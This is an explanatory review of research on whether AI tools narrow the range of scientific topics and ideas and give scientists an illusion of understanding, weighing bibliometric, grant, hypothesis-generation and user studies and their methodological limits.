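1. Scientists have too little time and worry about their own biases, and AI tools promise to help with both.
2. This promise leads scientists to trust the tools as partners.
3. People who rely on a trusted source tend to mistake its knowledge for their own.
4. Cheap, fast and prestigious methods spread, and AI makes some methods and questions much cheaper than others.
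5. AI tools carry the standpoints of their developers and training data, so replacing people with them reduces the range of standpoints.
6. A science with fewer methods and standpoints is more vulnerable to error and misses more discoveries.
7. The illusions keep scientists from noticing the loss, so they don't correct it.

Messeri and Crockett support several of these premises with earlier research. Experiments found that people trust AI more when a task seems objective or difficult, or when their workload is heavy. People who look up explanations online overestimate their own knowledge, and so do students who answer test questions with AI. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour. For premise 6, Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that teams whose members think differently solve problems better. The eight AI reviewers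 whose shared errors didn't cancel out are a more recent example of the same principle.

Premises 5 and 7 are more doubtful. Adding a model to a team of four scientists doesn't remove anyone's viewpoint, although the four may start to agree with the model. And scientists are clearly aware of the narrowing of research, since they keep publishing studies that try to measure it. But awareness may not be enough to reverse the narrowing if using AI helps a scientist's career.

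### Do papers that use AI cover less ground?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of that conflict between careers and science. It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A small language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. The most common methods were older ones, such as image-recognition networks, so the results are mainly about machine learning in general and only partly about language models.

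Hao and colleagues measured the spread of topics as follows:

1. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Papers on similar topics get similar numbers, so each paper has a position in a kind of map.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field and find the average position *c* of each group.
3. The group's "knowledge extent" is the distance from *c* to the farthest paper: KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, where pᵢ is the position of paper *i*.
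4. They repeat this with 1,000 random draws and compare the medians.

The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance, not a share of topics lost, though the abstract calls it a reduction in the "volume" of topics. It also depends on the single farthest paper in each sample, so the extent might hardly change if the other 999 moved closer together. A second measure, entropy, takes the whole distribution into account and also showed AI papers concentrating on fewer problems.

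A more serious problem is that Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, which doesn't show whether science as a whole would be broader without AI. Papers that share a method usually have other things in common too, so papers that use electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than a random sample of their field. A comparison with a non-AI method of similar popularity would show whether AI is unusual. Even if it is, science as a whole narrows only if AI work displaces other work.

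The career benefits give some reason to expect displacement. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for others. But these figures exaggerate the gains, because scientists count as adopters only if they have published a paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, and AI had no effect on productivity, a scientist with 30 papers would still have a 20% chance of counting as an adopter, compared with 2% for a scientist with three.

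The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison doesn't completely remove the bias. The size of the gains also depends heavily on the method. In the study's first version, which has the same title, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported that adopters published 67% more papers and became leaders four years earlier. The narrowing of topics appeared in both versions.

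Data availability seems to explain much of the clustering. AI papers were disproportionately common where data were plentiful, but AI use had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena could lose attention because data on them are scarce.

Papers that cite the same AI paper also cite one another less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. If *n* papers cite the same original, n(n − 1)/2 citations among them are possible. Ten papers allow 45, so nine actual citations would give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which in this example would mean seven citations instead of nine. Hao and colleagues interpret this as many researchers working on the same popular topics without paying much attention to one another's work. However, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a slightly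 wider range than those that cited a non-AI paper, so individual AI papers don't lead to narrower follow-up work.

### Other measures of the same literature

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examined a much broader collection of 227 million works and also found that AI-based research concentrated on fewer topics. Among 347,522 articles in *PLOS ONE*, it found AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts. Studies that rely on abstracts to identify AI use therefore count many AI papers as non-AI, which probably makes differences between the two groups look smaller than they are.

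Evidence on the creativity of individual papers is more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) defines creativity as novelty, measured by unusual combinations of existing knowledge or by new phrases, combined with impact, measured by citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best on unusual combinations but less well on new phrases.

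These results are compatible with narrowing. If 100 biologists apply the same image-recognition network to 100 neglected plants, each paper may combine things that nobody has combined before, while the collection becomes more uniform. Ding and colleagues' measure also rises with citations, and AI papers are cited often, perhaps partly because AI is fashionable.

### Would fields have narrowed anyway?

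*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general narrowing. It follows whole fields over time, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For pairs of papers, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they share none.

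Topic diversity barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily from 2015, long before ChatGPT, as researchers converged on deep learning. AI narrowed that field because many researchers studied it, rather than because they used it as a tool. Diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of the drop came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' roles. The drop largely disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases.

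Two random papers share so few terms that the average distance is always close to 1, so this measure could miss a small change. Published papers also reflect ideas that are sometimes years old, so grant proposals should show a change sooner.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, examined proposals and awards at two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated AI use from word patterns and measured how much each abstract differed from everything the agency had funded the year before. They compared grants from the same investigator, so lasting differences between adopters and non-adopters can't explain the results.

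An award at the 75th percentile of AI use had an expected rank for distinctiveness about 5 percentile points lower than one at the 25th percentile at NSF, and about 4 points lower at NIH. Smoother prose doesn't seem to explain the difference, because having a model rewrite old abstracts left their distinctiveness almost unchanged. But investigators may use AI more often for routine proposals than for ambitious ones, so Qian and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference.

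The same increase in AI use was associated with a 4-point higher chance of funding at NIH and no significant change at NSF. Scientists applying to NIH may therefore have an incentive to submit less distinctive proposals, whether or not they use AI.

### Ideas from 26 models

Models can also narrow research through the hypotheses they suggest. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (later retitled), using 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists rated the ones proposed for their own papers.

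Bao and colleagues measured diversity by comparing embeddings of the hypotheses that different models wrote for the same paper. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Models that answer without long reasoning produced the most similar hypotheses. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range, but the comparison between their range and that of humans was inconclusive.

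This weakens the case that AI must make ideas more uniform. The reasoning models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may produce an even wider range of ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes theoretical work in which Gans similarly predicts that AI of moderate ability favours incremental research, while sufficiently capable AI makes exploration worthwhile. A wide range isn't valuable in itself, though, since a model that proposed irrelevant hypotheses would also look diverse.

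Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, such as "ten minutes of wind a day makes no difference to tomato stems". According to their abstract, no model spontaneously proposed any, but the detailed results show only that every model proposed them less often than people, who also rarely did. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' lower rate to their training data, because scientists rarely publish null results.

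The comparison probably favours the humans, because their hypotheses came from finished papers and some authors may have written a null hypothesis after finding no effect. A model that has to solve a puzzle will also tend to propose that something has an effect. A laboratory that tests a positive hypothesis can still report a null result.

Unreported null results do more direct damage because readers who see only significant results, like readers shown only the best of 20 comparisons, may believe in an effect that arose by chance. In 39 million papers from medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with at least one null claim had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. The fall was stronger in medicine, where AI use is more common. The spread of topics in medicine also narrowed after an initial expansion. Both patterns fit an effect of AI, but a before-and-after comparison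 of two fields can't rule out other causes.

Scientists' own preferences may narrow research even when models offer variety. The scientists in the survey were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. They considered such ideas less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. How likely an idea seemed to be true affected their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as how novel it seemed.

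### Feeling that one understands

Evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth comes mostly from people who aren't scientists. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a study, motivated by students' use of AI, in which 85 participants completed two learning tasks with different chatbot designs. An ordinary chatbot left participants feeling strongly that they understood the material, but they learned less with it than with any other design. The study comes close to demonstrating the illusion directly, because the researchers measured both the feeling of understanding and the learning.

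Other experiments show only part of the pattern. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without explanations by a language model. The explanations raised their feeling of understanding by an average of 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 68% of people felt they understood more. They may really have understood more, since a good explanation should increase both real and felt understanding.

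*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam. Those who received a language model's explanations with an AI's answers reported the greatest understanding. They also had the best rates of accepting correct answers (89.2%) and recovering from wrong ones (47.5%), but they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

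If these rates stayed the same, human checking would improve on the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy was below about 81%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, for example, the person and AI together would be right 85% of the time (0.9 × 89.2% + 0.1 × 47.5%).

People overestimate other benefits of AI as well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. People expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5 seconds. This error is about time rather than understanding, but a scientist who makes it may hand work to AI for very little gain.

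None of these experiments tested scientists on their own research. Expertise might protect them, because a biologist can notice a false explanation of plant growth that a novice would accept. Messeri and Crockett consider this an open question and point out that scientists may use AI outside their own field, where they are less able to spot mistakes.

These experiments also don't show that people lose skills, since someone who learns little from a chatbot hasn't necessarily become worse at anything. To measure skill loss, a study would have to test how well experienced researchers work without AI, both before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar researchers who hadn't used it.

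### Remedies that researchers have tested

A chatbot's design can help people judge more accurately how much they understand. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that gave guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. A chatbot that used "future-self explanations" took more mental effort, but people's sense of their understanding came closest to what they had learned. Scientists who need to know when to consult a specialist may benefit more from future-self explanations, even if guided hints teach them more.

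Bao and colleagues tried to improve automated judges of research ideas. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with scientists' ratings, partly because the judges gave nearly everything a middling score. Encouraging extreme scores and adding web search each helped little. Giving the judges a profile of the scientist helped in most cases, but only slightly.

Training a model on the scientists' ratings worked better. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the idea that a biologist considered more novel 69% of the time. Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 percentage points over the strongest existing judges, but those judges had to rate each idea separately. When general models chose directly between two ideas, the best was right 59% to 61% of the time, so the real advantage in biology is probably 3 to 8 points. These direct choices were also unreliable, because rewording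 the question could change them.

An AI judge trained on scientists' ratings may also copy their preference for the familiar. If many laboratories used the same judge to choose projects, unusual ideas could become even harder to pursue. Hao and colleagues suggest a remedy for a different cause of narrow research, the attraction of topics with plentiful data. They want AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data instead of only analysing existing data, but they have not tested whether this would widen the range of research.
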